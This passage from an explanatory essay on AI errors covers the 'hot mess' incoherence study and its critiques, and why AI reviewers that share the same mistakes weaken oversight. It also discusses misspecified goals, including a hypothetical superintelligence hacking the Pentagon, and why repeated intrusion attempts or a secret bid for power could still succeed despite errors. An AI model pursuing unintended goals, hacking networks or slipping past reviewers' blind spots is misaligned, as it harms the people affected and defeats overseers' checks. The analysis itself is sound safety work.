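The finding about length is the most secure, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions its cause. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. A differently built system might well then show the same pattern on the same questions, which would make the finding more relevant to human-level AGI but less informative about language models. *The hot mess paper conflates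 three distinct failure modes* adds that "incoherence" covers at least three problems with different causes and different fixes.

The study is decent evidence that 2025 models' errors were less consistent on longer tasks, but weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would have accidents or pursue a wrong goal.

### Whether human-like errors are safer

People have long experience of catching each other's mistakes. Airliners carry two pilots, companies hire auditors, and courts hear appeals. A nurse who knows that people misplace decimal points will look out for a dose ten times too large, and would catch the same mistake by a machine. But if AI mistakes are as weird as Schneier and Sanders describe, the usual checks may miss them, which is the argument for designing systems to err as people do.

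But a reviewer can catch only the errors she recognises. She would easily reject an obviously false claim, such as that cabbages eat goats. But if believable conclusions misled her as easily as they misled people in the older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, she would catch only about 10 of every 100 invalid arguments with such conclusions. Warning her to expect bad arguments might help, but only with biases that somebody has already identified.

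Reviewers can catch a human-like error more easily if it occurs where they expect trouble, but less easily if it is likely to mislead them too. A misplaced decimal point is relatively easy to catch because people often make this mistake but notice it when they look. If an AI shared our weakness for believable conclusions, reviewers would approve its worst errors.

Repeating the task won't expose a shared bias either. Asking twice catches many guesses, because the answers vary, but a system misled by a believable conclusion will probably be misled again.

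A second AI could do the reviewing instead, and it needn't share human biases. But when two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goel and others titled "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight". If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent get past both, but the second reviewer adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. A checker that works differently, such as a program that looks up every citation, may be more useful than another human or AI reviewer.

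### Mistakes about goals and ethics

A badly chosen goal produces no obvious sign of error, unlike a broken program, which crashes, or a false citation, which leads to no source. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* distinguishes such a goal from an ordinary malfunction, such as a facial recognition system that identifies the wrong person in a court case. Its example is a hypothetical superintelligence that hacks into the Pentagon without any larger plan, only because it happened to adopt that goal.

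The post doesn't claim that this is the greatest danger, and it notes that emotional outbursts seemed fairly easy to train away. The writer accepts in the comments that irrational failures should become rarer as models improve, but sees no guarantee that they will disappear before AGI arrives. A single such failure in a very powerful system might be enough to cause a disaster.

Measuring these mistakes is hard because there is often no agreed answer to compare them with. Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only where they had a target, such as the right option or a program that passes its tests. For open-ended questions about AI risk, they measured only how much the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. This suggests it had no settled answer, but even if it had given the same answer 30 times, the measurement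 would not have shown whether that answer was good.

Moral judgements have the same problem. Researchers could detect the chatbots' habit of answering "no" to dilemmas without knowing the right answers, because two opposite questions can't both have the answer "no". That test would miss a moral mistake that a chatbot made in every wording. Human reviewers might miss it too, if they shared it. Reviewers in a society where most people accepted slavery would probably have approved of a machine that accepted it.

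Greater ability may not help with goals that developers specify badly. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their experiments, but worry that it would come to dominate where rewards are poorly specified, because a more capable model closes the first gap and behaves more consistently. Such a model would very reliably do something its developers didn't intend. Right-or-wrong marking is a mild version of this problem, and an unusual one because anyone with an answer key can see the result.

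### From "it hallucinates" to "it is not dangerous"

Hallucinations are a poor measure of a chatbot's general ability, so they are a poor reason to dismiss the dangers of AI. GPT-5.5, for example, had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of expert knowledge but still usually guessed when it didn't know the answer.

Unreliability gives some protection. A system that makes many mistakes is unlikely to carry out a long plan in which every step has to work, whether to build a moon rocket or to secretly take power. But some kinds of harm need only one success. If an attempt to break into a computer network works 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 99.3 percent. The risk would be lower if early failures alerted the defenders, and much lower if every attempt failed for the same reason.

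An inconsistent system can also be very powerful. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this rule, a system with ten times the capability of its rival and half the coherence would still be five times as effective. The rule is only a postulate, but large companies and governments can work against themselves and still overpower most individuals.

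An unreliable system in charge of a power plant could cause an accident through its errors, without planning to. A hallucinating model is therefore more of a threat as an operator than as a schemer, and how much harm it can do depends largely on what people let it control.
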